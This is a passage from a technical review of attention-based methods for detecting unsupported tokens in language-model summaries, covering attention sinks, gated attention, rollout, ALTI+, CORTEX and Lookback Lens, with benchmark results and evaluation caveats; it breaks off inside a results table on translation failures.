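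SinkProbe had the highest AUROC in 23 of 28 combinations of model and dataset, but usually by a small margin. The tests covered question answering and mathematics, not summaries. The reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD 2.0 is perhaps the closest to summarisation, because its answers come from a passage. SinkProbe's AUROC on that dataset averaged 0.780 over four models, compared with 0.773 for Lookback Lens.

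The strongest sink was nearly always in the prompt, typically at the first token. Weaker sinks were more often in the generated answer, and detection improved markedly when the researchers kept two to five sinks per head. They argue that sinks in the answer take attention away from the prompt and are associated with hallucination. Sinks in the prompt raise the total attention on the prompt without showing that the model uses its content, so they don't reliably mean a lower risk. On this view, high total attention on the source is reassuring only if it isn't concentrated on a sink.

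Binkowski and colleagues also found that their classifier tended to rely on sinks with unusually long value vectors. These sinks can dominate a head's output, unlike the nearly empty ones described above. The pattern did not hold in every layer, and the researchers note that a correlation doesn't show that sinks cause hallucinations. Length is another possible explanation, because the average attention a token receives depends partly on how many tokens follow it. None of the six detectors in their comparison used length alone.

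### Gates and learned sinks

Some recent open models give each head another way to do nothing, which changes what the weights mean. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the designers describe a learned number in the softmax denominator of every head. With *s* for this number and xᵢ for the query-key scores, the weights become

aᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(s) + Σⱼ exp(xⱼ))

*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes the same design in another open model. The extra term works like a position that takes attention and has no value vector. As *Heads of Security* (2026) explains, gpt-oss discards the sink's share and does not rescale the remaining weights. They therefore sum to less than 1:

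m(S) + m(G) + m(T) = 1 − sink share

Suppose the exponentiated scores add up to 6 for the source, 3 for the summary and 1 for the rest of the prompt. Source mass is 0.60 without the extra term exp(s), and 0.30 if exp(s) is 10. Doubling all the token scores after exponentiation, while exp(s) stays at 10, raises source mass to 0.40, although the ratio of source to summary is the same. Renormalised mass is 0.67 in all three cases, and the lookback ratio doesn't change either, because the denominator cancels. A program that computes source mass as 1 minus the attention on all other tokens would wrongly count the share taken by exp(s) as attention on the source.

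The learned term doesn't fully replace sinks on the first token. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) still finds them in gpt-oss-20b, mainly in the middle layers, and suggests this is because a first token can pass on a constant vector, whereas the learned term adds nothing to the output. Half of the layers in gpt-oss also attend only to the most recent 128 tokens. If the model writes more reasoning than that before the summary, these layers have a source mass of exactly zero throughout the summary.

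Gated attention leaves the weights summing to 1 but scales what comes out:

output = g × Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ

The gate *g* lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the current position. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang et al., 2025) compared models trained with and without such gates. The gates reduced the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer from 83% to 4%. A gated head can pass on almost nothing by setting its gate near 0, so it no longer needs an attention sink for that purpose.

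Gating makes source mass harder to interpret. A head with a source mass of 0.7 and a gate of 0.02 passes on less from the source than one with a source mass of 0.2 and a gate of 0.9, if their value vectors are equally long. An idle head usually has low source mass in an ungated model, because the sink takes most of its attention, but may have high source mass in a gated one. Multiplying each weight by the gate would restore the missing information. But in the best version of Qiu and colleagues' design, every entry of the output vector has its own gate, so one would have to apply the gates to the value vectors before measuring their lengths.

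Models with these changes often also have layers with no attention weights. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) reports that Qwen3.6-27B has full attention in only 16 of its 64 layers, and that a sink in one of these often disappears by the next. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), a plan for testing the open model Kimi K3, warns that a hybrid model can appear to have weak sinks simply because the average leaves out three quarters of its layers. It therefore proposes reporting each layer's value and the number of layers in the average. The same precaution makes sense for source mass, since an average over 16 layers may reflect little of what the other 48 pass on.

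## Can a token draw on the source without attending to it?

Attention weights show which positions a token reads from, but not where those positions got their content. While a model writes a summary, the vector at each summary position collects information from the source, layer by layer. Later tokens can read that information from the summary positions without attending to the source. Source mass does not count this indirect use of the source, even after a correction for short value vectors.

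Suppose the Arden article also names an engineer, Lindqvist, and the model splits the name into the tokens "Lind" and "qvist". Once the model has written "Lind", it may be able to finish the name from that token and from what earlier positions have stored about the engineer. The source supports "qvist" as fully as "Lind", but "qvist" could have a much lower source mass. Similarly, the model chooses "It" in "It will cost two million euros" mainly because the summary has just mentioned the footbridge.

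Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, cite earlier work on tokens that depend heavily on the translation so far, such as particles and the closing parts of words. When a translation model predicts these tokens, its cross-attention tends to move to the source's final punctuation and end marker, whose value vectors are almost zero. Their own measurements also showed that, in nearly every layer, the more attention the end marker received, the more of the output came from the translation so far.

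### A two-step calculation

Suppose a token puts 0.2 of its attention on the source and 0.8 on one earlier summary token. That earlier token drew 0.9 from the source and 0.1 from the instruction. The later token's traced share, which includes what it got from the source indirectly, is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92

Its source mass is only 0.20. In a longer summary, the same rule applies to each token in turn:

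traced share of token t = m(S) + Σⱼ aⱼ × (traced share of token j), summed over earlier summary tokens j

The rule treats attention weights as amounts of content. It assumes that contributions add up without cancelling, and that the later token takes a proportional sample of whatever the earlier one holds. If the later token reads only that the earlier one is a singular noun, 0.92 is far too high. The rule also ignores layers. A head in layer 5 can read only what the earlier position had collected by the end of layer 4, so it can't use source content that arrived there in layer 20.

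Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, apply this kind of calculation to any method that scores the direct influence of one token on another. Their framework, CAGE, sets negative scores to zero, rescales each token's scores to sum to 1, and passes influence back through the generated text to the prompt. They tested it by deleting the highest-scoring prompt sentences and measuring how fast the original output became less likely. In their main results, on tasks that need several steps, CAGE beat direct scores in all 80 comparisons. For the one base method that uses attention weights, it improved one of their two measures by 1% to 11%. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) similarly adds up paths of every length through the reasoning tokens of models that handle images and text.

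Indirect routes matter more when a model works from its own earlier text. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, studied conversations in which a model calls tools and restates their results. Their method finds the earlier messages that received the most attention, then asks which messages those depended on, and repeats until it reaches the original sources. The table shows the percentage of original sources found on one dataset, using attention averaged over all heads:

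| | 1–4 messages back | 10 or more messages back |
|---|---|---|
| Used directly, single pass | 65.0% | 31.8% |
| Used through 2–3 steps, single pass | 29.9% | 16.4% |
| Used directly, repeated tracing | 90.4% | 95.5% |
| Used through 2–3 steps, repeated tracing | 91.4% | 91.4% |

One or two extra steps hurt a single tracing pass about as much as a long distance did, so distance alone doesn't explain the missed sources. Repeated tracing took three to four times as long as a single pass. It also raised the share of sources found from 58.5% to 80.7% for a method that compares only the meaning of texts and doesn't use the model's internals. Much of the gain therefore comes from following the structure of the conversation, regardless of what the scores measure. Language models produced the reference answers, though people checked a sample.

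Summarising an article in chunks and then merging the chunk summaries is an extreme case of the same problem. The prompt for the merging step need not include the article, so a well-supported final summary may have no source mass.

### Rollout and flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trace attention through the layers. A layer adds the output of its attention heads to the vector already at each position, so part of the old vector always survives. Their first method, attention rollout, assumes that half does. With W for a layer's attention matrix, averaged over heads, and I for the identity matrix, which leaves every position as it was,

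A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

Rollout multiplies these matrices from the first layer to the last. This example uses the two tokens from the calculation above and assumes that both layers of a two-layer model have the same attention weights and that source positions hold only source content. After the first layer, the earlier token's vector is 0.50 its own and 0.45 from the source. After the second, the later token's vector is 0.33 from the source, 0.40 from the earlier token, 0.25 its own and 0.02 from the instruction. Its source share is 0.33 instead of 0.92 because most of the source content has not yet reached it. With more such layers, the share would approach 0.92.

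Their second method, attention flow, treats attention weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from an input token to the output. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the path.

They tested both methods on a six-layer model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They measured each word's importance by replacing one word at a time with an unknown-word marker. In the last layer, importance had a rank correlation of 0.29 with raw attention, 0.71 with rollout and 0.70 with flow. But on a sentiment model, where they measured importance with gradients, none of the three correlations exceeded 0.14.

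Flow takes far more computation than rollout. For d layers and n tokens, Abnar and Zuidema give the order of computation as d·n² for rollout and d²·n⁴ for flow. With 32 layers and 1,100 tokens, those expressions come to about 39 million and 1.5 quadrillion. *AtMan* (2023) says flow takes too much computation to use with large language models.

Both methods have a further problem in the decoder-only models that write summaries. Abnar and Zuidema's model let every position attend to every other, and they warn that both methods would favour early tokens in a decoder. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves that when each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, attention traced through more and more layers converges on the first token, regardless of the text. In a summary, this would first shift traced attention from the summary to the source, increasing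 the source's share for supported and unsupported tokens alike. With enough layers, traced attention would shift further, to the start of the prompt.

The drift comes partly from how rollout treats the surviving vector. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fixed half with a proportion estimated for each layer. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, this reduced the mismatch between rollout and the measured influence of each position by about 85%. The comparison used profiles averaged over many texts, so it doesn't establish that the corrected rollout is accurate for a single token. AtMan tested ordinary rollout on individual passages, using a decoder and the question-answering dataset SQuAD. Rollout's mean average precision at finding the relevant text was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for AtMan's own method, which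 perturbs the attention and observes the effect.

### Relevance propagation and ALTI+

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Voita and colleagues adapted to translation, works backwards from the score of the predicted word through the whole network, including the feed-forward parts that rollout leaves out. It can also start from the score of "June" instead of "May", and the results could differ even though the attention weights at that step are the same. It requires a backward pass for each word and special rules for operations such as the softmax.

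The source's contribution still drifts with length when traced this way. In Voita and colleagues' translation model, it fell as the sentence grew and dropped sharply at the end marker. The method also handles evidence against a word poorly. The researchers kept only positive contributions because including negative ones gave patterns that looked unreasonable to them. They report averages over 1,000 sentence pairs of equal length, which show tendencies but don't test whether the method is reliable for a single token.

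ALTI+, the method of Ferrando and colleagues, keeps rollout's multiplication through the layers but replaces the attention weights. If y is the output vector of an attention step and xⱼ is the part that came from position j, then

contribution of j ∝ max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − xⱼ‖)

The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. A part counts for more if it brings the total closer to y, so the measure depends on direction as well as length. It also measures how much of the old vector remains, whereas rollout assumes half. When Ferrando and colleagues used the contributions to match translated words to source words, the error rate was 38.8%, compared with 47.7% for raw weights and 41.4% for vector lengths. The method takes more computation than rollout because it needs a full vector for each pair of positions in every layer.

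ALTI+ leaves out the feed-forward networks and the final step that turns the last vector into word probabilities, so it gives the same result for every candidate word, as attention weights do. *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (2024) applies the underlying method to decoder-only models, so the method could be used on summaries too.

Ferrando and colleagues induced hallucinations by inserting an unknown-word marker into the partial translation, and the source's contribution fell. This test has the same limitation as the one Voita and colleagues ran with random openings. Both tests altered the partial translation, and Xu and colleagues found no such drop in hallucinations that occurred without tampering.

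All three methods trace content through the model's vectors and stop at words the model has already written. They attribute "Lind" to the summary, although the model wrote it because it was in the article. The two-step calculation and CAGE trace further back, to what led the model to choose that word.

### CORTEX

Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (2026), in *CORTEX*, built a detector that allows for indirect support. It is designed for answers based on retrieved documents. An open model reads the finished answer twice, once with the documents in the prompt and once without. For each answer token i, CORTEX takes the vector h from the last layer in both readings and subtracts:

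Δhᵢ = hᵢ with documents − hᵢ without documents

A large or distinctive change suggests that the documents affect how the model processes the token. But processing of a supported token can also change very little, because the second reading still contains the whole answer. "Lind" appears in both readings, so the model may predict "qvist" in both.

CORTEX therefore also computes how much the preceding answer tokens changed, weighted by the current token's attention to them, and subtracts the result:

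cᵢ = Δhᵢ − Σⱼ aᵢⱼ Δhⱼ, summed over earlier answer tokens j

The vector cᵢ is the part of the token's change that its predecessors don't account for. In CORTEX, a small neural network receives both Δhᵢ and cᵢ and returns a probability that the token is unsupported. The network learns from labelled tokens which combinations of direct and inherited change are associated with errors, whereas the two-step calculation adds up an amount of support.

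The last step is smoothing. People usually mark unsupported text in stretches of several words, so CORTEX sets the probability that neighbouring tokens have the same label to 0.993. It then recomputes each token's probability from the scores of the whole answer.

Furumai and colleagues measured the effect of each part on the question-answering portion of RAGTruth, with Qwen3-8B as the reader. They report average precision, which summarises the share of flagged tokens that are unsupported, across all thresholds. A near-random baseline scored about 0.05.

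| Parts used | Average precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Δh | 0.473 | 0.907 |
| Δh and c | 0.534 | 0.916 |
| Δh, c and smoothing | 0.594 | 0.937 |

The change vector alone did about as well as RAGLens, the best competing method, which scored 0.458 and 0.908 from a single reading with the documents. So CORTEX's advantage before smoothing came mainly from adding c. This fits the idea that support passes through earlier tokens, but c also gives the network information about a token's neighbours, which would help in any case because errors span adjacent tokens. A version with a plain average of the preceding changes would have separated the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report one.

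Smoothing helps other detectors too. It raised RAGLens to 0.507 on the same data, still below CORTEX. On HalluRAG, a second dataset in which GPT-4o labeled whole sentences, smoothed RAGLens had slightly higher average precision than smoothed CORTEX with two of the three reader models.

Strong smoothing could make it harder to catch a single wrong word in a summary. Suppose "June" is the only error and its neighbours' scores indicate that they are almost certainly supported. To flag only "June", the label has to switch from supported to unsupported and back, and each switch has odds of about 1 to 142. The raw score for "June" would have to exceed 0.9999 before the smoothed probability passed one half. A lower threshold could still catch the word, but Furumai and colleagues didn't test CORTEX on summaries.

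### When the earlier token is wrong

Tracing can also make false text look supported. Suppose the source says that work will start in May, but the summary says June and later mentions "the June start". When the model wrote the first "June", 0.9 of its attention was on the source, perhaps on the word "May". If the second "June" puts 0.2 on the source and 0.8 on the first "June", its traced share is 0.92, the same as in the supported example. The traced share reflects the source's influence on the text, even though the model got the month wrong.

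In CAGE, when the influences on a generated token are traced back through earlier tokens, the prompt's share is always 1. The first generated token can draw only on the prompt. The second draws on the prompt and the first token, so all the influence on it ultimately comes from the prompt too, and the same holds for every later token. Only the split between the source and the rest of the prompt can vary. Full tracing could make almost everything look supported, while indirectly supported tokens look suspect when judged by source mass.

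One could reduce the credit that passes through doubtful tokens. If the first "June" had a 10% chance of being supported, the second would get a credit of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.27. But this requires a detector that can already flag the first error. CORTEX might learn something similar from its labels, though Furumai and colleagues don't report results for repeated errors separately.

Attention that reaches the source has a similar problem, because source positions hold mixed content. In the translation encoders that Ferrando and colleagues measured, only 41% to 47% of the final vector at a source position came from the token at that position, and the rest came from other source tokens. In a summariser, a head that attends to "May" could therefore pick up something about Monday's vote instead. The feed-forward networks can also add parametric knowledge to a source position, so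 a head that attends to "Arden" could pick up a fact that the article never states.

Attention within the summary can still help to find errors. Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, trained a detector that doesn't use attention on the source. It uses how much attention each output token receives from later ones and how widely attention is spread. Their theory is that later tokens may attend less to an unreliable one. On RAGTruth summaries, the detector's best F1 score was 44.5, compared with 41.6 for a language model fine-tuned for the task. Lookback Lens scored 0.0 because it learned to label almost everything as supported. The comparison with Lookback Lens is weak evidence about the value of attention on the source, since Ogasa and Arase also used a much more powerful classifier. Their theory also doesn't cover the repeated "June", where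 the later text relies on the error.

Tracing can be more useful after something else has flagged an error. Tang and colleagues included unsupported statements in their tests and found that repeated tracing was much better than a single pass at locating where a wrong value had entered the conversation. Repeated tracing could lead a reader from the second "June" to the first, and then to "May" in the article. The reader would still have to compare the words, and Tang and colleagues warn that a recovered path doesn't prove a statement true.

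## How well does the score predict factual support?

Most published tests evaluate classifiers that learn a separate weight for each attention head, rather than the plain score. They therefore measure how well attention predicts support when labelled examples are available for training. The plain score is the special case in which every head gets the same weight, so on data like the training data it should do no better than a well-trained classifier, and it may do far worse. Yan et al. and Onyshchuk et al. tested untrained, head-averaged scores on summaries, but only Yan et al.'s ClinTrace accounts for how much attention falls on the source.

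### Marked spans and running text

For Lookback Lens, Chuang and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model summarise 1,000 CNN and Daily Mail articles and answer 2,655 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries with passages that answer them. GPT-4o marked the unsupported parts. They trained detectors on one task and tested them on the other, with these AUROCs:

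| Detector | Marked spans: summaries | Marked spans: answers | 8-token windows: summaries | 8-token windows: answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 0.853 | 0.820 | 0.661 | 0.660 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | 0.836 | 0.847 | 0.577 | 0.588 |
| Large entailment model | 0.766 | 0.586 | 0.571 | 0.618 |

The hidden states are the model's internal vectors. The entailment model is a separate network trained on about 731,000 labelled examples to predict whether one text follows from another.

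On marked spans, the lookback ratios transfer to a new task about as well as the hidden states, using 1,024 numbers instead of 4,096. But a new summary doesn't come with marked spans, so the window figure of 0.66 is closer to what a user would get. The eight-token windows also put the entailment model at a disadvantage, because they often don't contain a complete statement.

When Chuang and colleagues trained and tested on windows from the same task, Lookback Lens did much better, with AUROCs of 0.871 on answers and 0.853 on summaries. These scores probably don't carry over to new documents, even for the same task. Matys and colleagues retrained Lookback Lens on CNN and Daily Mail summaries and got 0.882 in cross-validation, but only 0.700 on XSum, a collection of BBC articles. Their own detector, based on source mass, fell from 0.885 to 0.706. One possible cause of the drop is that neighbouring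 windows share up to seven of their eight tokens, so a random split can put nearly identical windows in both the training and test sets. Another is that the two collections differ in style. An AUROC of about 0.70 is a more realistic expectation for a trained detector on news summaries from a new source.

### Source mass against the lookback ratio

Matys and colleagues compared the two scores on text from the same Llama 2 model. These AUROCs are for detectors trained on CNN and Daily Mail summaries:

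| Detector | XSum (summaries) | HotpotQA (answers) | Natural Questions (answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens, retrained | 0.700 | 0.523 | 0.521 |
| Source mass of each head | 0.706 | 0.724 | 0.660 |

Lookback Lens and source mass perform almost equally well on summaries. They differ greatly only when transferred from summaries to question answering. When transferred from question answering to summaries, Lookback Lens scored 0.643 on XSum and 0.681 on CNN/Daily Mail. Source mass scored slightly higher on both when it used about half of the attention heads, but lower on XSum when it used all of them.

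The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of using a sum instead of a ratio, because the detectors also differ in what they count as context and which step's attention weights they use, and only the source-mass detector has a length feature. Any of these differences could affect the results when the task changes, since question-answering and summarisation prompts differ in length and layout.

The original classifiers, published by Chuang's team, also seem sensitive to the prompt. On Natural Questions, the summary-trained classifier scored 0.660 in the original paper but 0.506 when Matys and colleagues applied it to their own data from the same model and question collection. The question-trained classifier's score on CNN and Daily Mail summaries fell less, from 0.661 to 0.635. A detector of this kind can evidently stop working when the setup changes, even if the language model stays the same.

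Other models gave similar results on summaries. With all heads and training on CNN and Daily Mail, the best attention measure for each model reached 0.714 on XSum for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.703 for Phi-3.5-mini and 0.662 for Gemma 2 9B. Gemma's lower score may partly reflect a shortage of bad summaries to train on. GPT-4o judged 92.6% of its CNN and Daily Mail summaries truthful, leaving about 74 bad ones, compared with about 256 for Llama 2. This problem will grow as models improve, because they will make fewer of the errors a detector needs as training examples.

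The studies in this section that test summaries all took attention weights from models with 13 billion parameters or fewer. Several used Llama 2, which dates from 2023. Newer and larger models may make different errors, and the results here don't show whether attention would reveal them.

### Labels from a language model

Both teams relied on GPT-4o's labels and checked a sample of them against human judgement. Chuang and colleagues had people review 70 summarisation examples and found 97% agreement, though with so few examples the true rate could be as low as 90%. Matys and colleagues compared GPT-4o with one expert on 75 samples and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.7. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If half of the examples were unsupported, as in the Chuang team's data, 97% agreement would mean a kappa of about 0.94, so the second check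 found considerably more disagreement than the first.

Random labelling errors pull a measured AUROC towards 0.5. If *p* is the fraction of items labelled unsupported that really are unsupported, and *q* is the fraction of items labelled supported that really are supported, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (p + q − 1)

With p = 0.80 and q = 0.95, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would have a measured AUROC of 0.725. Some of the modest results above may therefore understate how well the detectors perform.

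Random errors in a language model judge's labels tend to lower a classifier's measured AUROC, but systematic errors can make it too high. For example, the judge may tend to mark unusual wording or long inferences as unsupported, and the classifier can learn to predict these errors from attention patterns. Human labels on the same texts would show which effect is larger.

### Choosing between candidate sentences

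Chuang and colleagues also used Lookback Lens to steer the model while it wrote, by choosing repeatedly among eight short continuations. They trained the detector on CNN and Daily Mail summaries and compared it with other selectors:

| Selector | XSum summaries judged correct | Natural Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None (always the likeliest token) | 49.0% | 71.2% |
| Lookback Lens | 58.6% | 74.2% |
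| Large entailment model | 59.0% | 74.2% |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | 48.9% | 73.0% |
| Entailment model trained on the same data as Lookback Lens | 44.1% | 72.5% |

On XSum, the gain was 96 more correct summaries out of 1,000. Sampling several candidates can't explain this gain by itself, because the hidden-state selector also chose among several candidates and gained nothing. Lookback Lens matched the large entailment model with roughly 700 times fewer training examples. The evidence is weaker on Natural Questions, where selectors using other internal signals from layers 24 and 32 both reached 73.9%, so using attention instead added little.

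GPT-4o labelled the training data for Lookback Lens and also judged the XSum summaries, so part of the improvement could come from a better fit to GPT-4o's preferences. However, its judgments of the summaries also agreed with people's 97% of the time. The Natural Questions result doesn't have this problem because its scores come from matching answers to known ones.

The method also helped a larger model, though less. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 started at 52.9% on XSum, and the detector transferred from the smaller model raised this by 3.2 points. It did so despite performing poorly on windows, with AUROCs of 0.588 on summaries and 0.605 on answers. Even a weak detector can improve a summary if it makes many choices that are each slightly better than random.

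### Labels from people

Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Contextual Hallucinations in Large Language Models with Frequency-Aware Attention*, tested several detectors on RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the unsupported spans. They argue that the total attention on the source leaves out useful detail, and that when a model generates an unsupported token, its attention jumps sharply from one source position to the next. In their example, a model answers a question about the best time to visit South America using a passage that mentions a rainy season. The model adds that the season lasts from December to March, which is not in the passage. Its attention on the passage has sharper peaks when it generates "December" than when it generates "rainy".

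To measure this, they treat the weights on successive source tokens as a signal, like a sound wave:

1. For each head, a Fourier transform splits the signal into slow and fast variation.
2. A filter removes the slow part.
3. The feature is the length of the remaining vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
4. The same steps give a second feature for the attention on the summary so far.
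5. A logistic regression combines the features of all heads.

The feature is zero if a head spreads its attention evenly over the source, and proportional to *a* if the head puts a weight *a* on one source token and nothing on the others. A head that copies "May" correctly from the Arden article could therefore also have a high value. Because the feature depends on both the amount of attention and how unevenly it is spread, the classifier has to learn what a high value means for each head.

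These are the AUROCs for single tokens in RAGTruth summaries:

| Detector | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast variation in attention (Fourier) | 0.743 | 0.736 | 0.804 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.716 | 0.670 | 0.795 |
| Entropy of attention | 0.672 | 0.687 | 0.787 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.667 | 0.591 | 0.717 |
| RefChecker | 0.608 | 0.635 | 0.660 |

SelfCheckGPT and RefChecker don't use attention. SelfCheckGPT compares several sampled outputs and treats inconsistency as a warning sign. RefChecker extracts claims and checks them against the source.

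Lookback Lens does about as well here as in the XSum tests, and the human labels make the result more convincing. The Fourier features do better, though the gain for Mistral is only 0.009. Summarisation was the hardest of RAGTruth's three tasks for Lookback Lens. It scored between 0.848 and 0.915 on question answering, and between 0.844 and 0.885 on business descriptions written from structured data. An average over all three tasks would overstate how well it works on summaries.

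Which detector does better also depends on the measure. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are wrong with the share of wrong items that the detector flags. It requires a threshold to turn scores into yes-or-no decisions, which can be hard even when the score ranks tokens well. SelfCheckGPT had a higher F1 on summaries than the Fourier features for Llama 2 7B (0.635 versus 0.588) and Mistral (0.697 versus 0.676), even though its AUROC was lower for both.

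Other work extracts more information from the same attention weights. In *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025) represent tokens as nodes in a graph linked by attention, add the model's internal activations, and train a graph neural network on the result. They prove that this network can reproduce earlier attention-based scores, and it outperformed the leading methods they compared it with. Such results show that attention patterns contain information about support, but not that low attention on the source is the informative part. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* derives a mathematical relationship between earlier attention-based scores and attention sinks, so sinks may explain some of the success of detectors like Lookback Lens.

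### When errors are rare

Ogasa and Arase report an F1 of 0.0 for Lookback Lens on summaries from the same dataset. On question answering, its F1 was 20.5 out of 100 with windows of eight tokens and 13.2 with single tokens. Ogasa and Arase blame the rarity of unsupported tokens and suggest that long inputs may also have been a problem.

The results of Qi and colleagues suggest that the rarity of unsupported tokens matters more than the length of the input. Lookback Lens ranked tokens reasonably well on their business descriptions, although the inputs were slightly longer on average than those for summarisation (788 tokens against 723). In Ogasa and Arase's test, its F1 on those descriptions was close to zero. Only about 3% of tokens in their summarisation test set are unsupported. A classifier trained on such data rarely gives any token a probability above one half of being unsupported, so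 it flags almost nothing at the usual threshold. A lower threshold would have given a better F1. Ogasa and Arase also took the attention from a different source, Llama 3 8B or Qwen2.5 7B reading text that other models had written.

Even with a better threshold, many flagged tokens would be supported. Suppose the scores of supported and unsupported tokens follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the AUROC is 0.72. A threshold that catches half of the unsupported tokens would also flag about 20% of the supported ones. If 3% of all tokens are unsupported, only about 1 in 15 flagged tokens would be unsupported. With an AUROC of 0.80, it would be about 1 in 9. Flagging whole sentences would make a larger share of flags correct, because a larger share of sentences than of tokens contain an error.

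Ogasa and Arase's own detector, which ignores attention on the source, found 51% of the tokens in obvious unsupported additions but only 19% of those in obvious contradictions of the source. Both this detector and a language model fine-tuned for the task had an F1 of 0.0 on summaries where less than 2% of the tokens were unsupported, such as a 100-token summary with a single wrong month.

### Averaging ten heads

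Volodichev and colleagues ran a newer test of something closer to a plain average. They averaged the lookback ratios of at most ten heads and used labels only to choose the heads, not to train a classifier. They ran Qwen3-8B on existing answers from six question-answering sources. The test included no summaries, but it shows how much a simple average depends on the choice of heads.

With attention heads chosen on the same source as the test data, the score's AUROC was 0.88 on RAGTruth and 0.82 on HaluEval, a general benchmark. On the other four sources, which cover medicine, finance and numerical reading, it was between 0.51 and 0.65. With heads chosen on one source and tested on the others, the average AUROC fell to 0.51, no better than guessing.

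The RAGTruth results varied most. Heads chosen on questions about biomedical research gave an AUROC of 0.80, but heads chosen on questions about COVID-19 gave 0.31, and heads chosen on all six sources together gave 0.36. An AUROC this far below 0.5 means that attention in those heads tended to be higher for unsupported answers than for supported ones. Each source had only about 150 test examples, so the individual figures are uncertain by about ±0.09, which is too little to explain the difference between 0.88 and 0.31.

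Volodichev and colleagues found that a simple word-count classifier reached an AUROC of 0.84 on the unfiltered benchmark without using the source, so it must have relied on differences in wording between the supported and unsupported answers. They filtered the data to reduce this effect. Any detector tested on unfiltered data of this kind could score well without measuring support, and an easy way to check is to run a baseline that uses only the output.

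### The untrained average on clinical summaries

Yan and colleagues tested ClinTrace on summaries of online conversations between doctors and patients and of radiology reports. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled each sentence as supported, partially supported or unsupported, and they counted the last two as unfaithful. About 38% of sentences were unfaithful for each model. They compared ClinTrace's groundedness score with a text-only baseline, the highest similarity between a summary sentence and any source sentence according to a small embedding model:

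| Measure | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness, best pooling rule | 0.767 | 0.586 |
| Groundedness, mean over tokens | 0.767 | 0.518 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.764 | 0.697 |

Averaged attention did as well as the embedding model for HuatuoGPT but much worse for Qwen3. The averaged results are fairer than those from the best rule for each model, because the researchers chose that rule using the evaluation data.

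The HuatuoGPT result could be useful in practice. Withholding the 20% of sentences with the lowest scores raised the share of faithful sentences from 61.7% to 72.6%. With 3,000 sentences, this implies that about 490 of the 600 withheld sentences, or 82%, were unfaithful. A clinician who checked only the withheld sentences would find about 43% of all the unfaithful ones, but more than a quarter of the remaining sentences would still be unfaithful. Withholding 60% raised the faithful share to 80.4%. For Qwen3, the faithful share started at 62.2% and never rose above about 65% with up to 60% of sentences withheld. Withholding more than 80% pushed it below the starting level.

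Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to medical training, which they think gives HuatuoGPT more structured attention. Comparing these two models can't establish this, because they also differ in their original training and design. HuatuoGPT builds on Qwen2.5-VL, an earlier model than Qwen3. Each model also wrote its own summaries, so the score was tested on different sentences. Comparing Qwen2.5-VL before and after the medical training, on the same documents, would be a much better test.

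The way the judge labels headings may explain part of Qwen3's poor result. In two of the four examples the researchers show, Qwen3 begins with the heading "IMPRESSION:", which the judge labels unsupported. The heading has the highest or second-highest groundedness in the summary. The researchers suggest this may be because the model attends strongly to the instruction to write an impression. Such headings make no claim, but they count as errors that the score misses. The researchers don't report how common they are. If one in six unfaithful items were a heading that scored above every faithful sentence, an AUROC of 0.70 on all other items would fall to 0.58 overall.

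Other features of the test could make the score look better than it is. In the examples, groundedness falls from the first real sentence to the last, and the invented medical reasoning comes at the end. In one summary, it falls from 0.027 for the patient's reported symptoms to 0.016 for a link to a hormonal disorder that nobody in the conversation had mentioned. Yan and colleagues connect the decline to the dilution of attention in longer text, but they include no baseline that uses position alone. They also report a single AUROC per model across both kinds of document. If one kind has shorter sources and fewer errors, the score can look predictive just by separating the two kinds, even if it can't rank sentences within either.

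### Concentration in cross-attention

Onyshchuk and colleagues tested another untrained score on both translation and summarisation. It measures how far the attention on the source is from an even spread, using the Wasserstein distance from optimal transport theory. This distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the weight moved times how far it moves. Their results provide no evidence about source mass, because they used encoder-decoder models, in which the attention on the source always sums to 1.

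The distance depends on both where the attention falls and how concentrated it is. In a source of four tokens, attention entirely on the last token is 1.5 positions from an even spread, while attention entirely on the second token is only 1.0 away. A decoder that concentrates its attention on the final full stop or end marker therefore gets an especially high value.

On 3,414 German-to-English translations, the score worked very well for the worst failures:

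| Type of failure | Distance from even spread | Consistency of the top position | Distance from correct translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully detached from the source | 0.937 | 0.957 | 0.801 |
| Largely unsupported | 0.629 | 0.672 | 0.770 |
| Repetitive | 0.568 | 0.508 | 0.790 |

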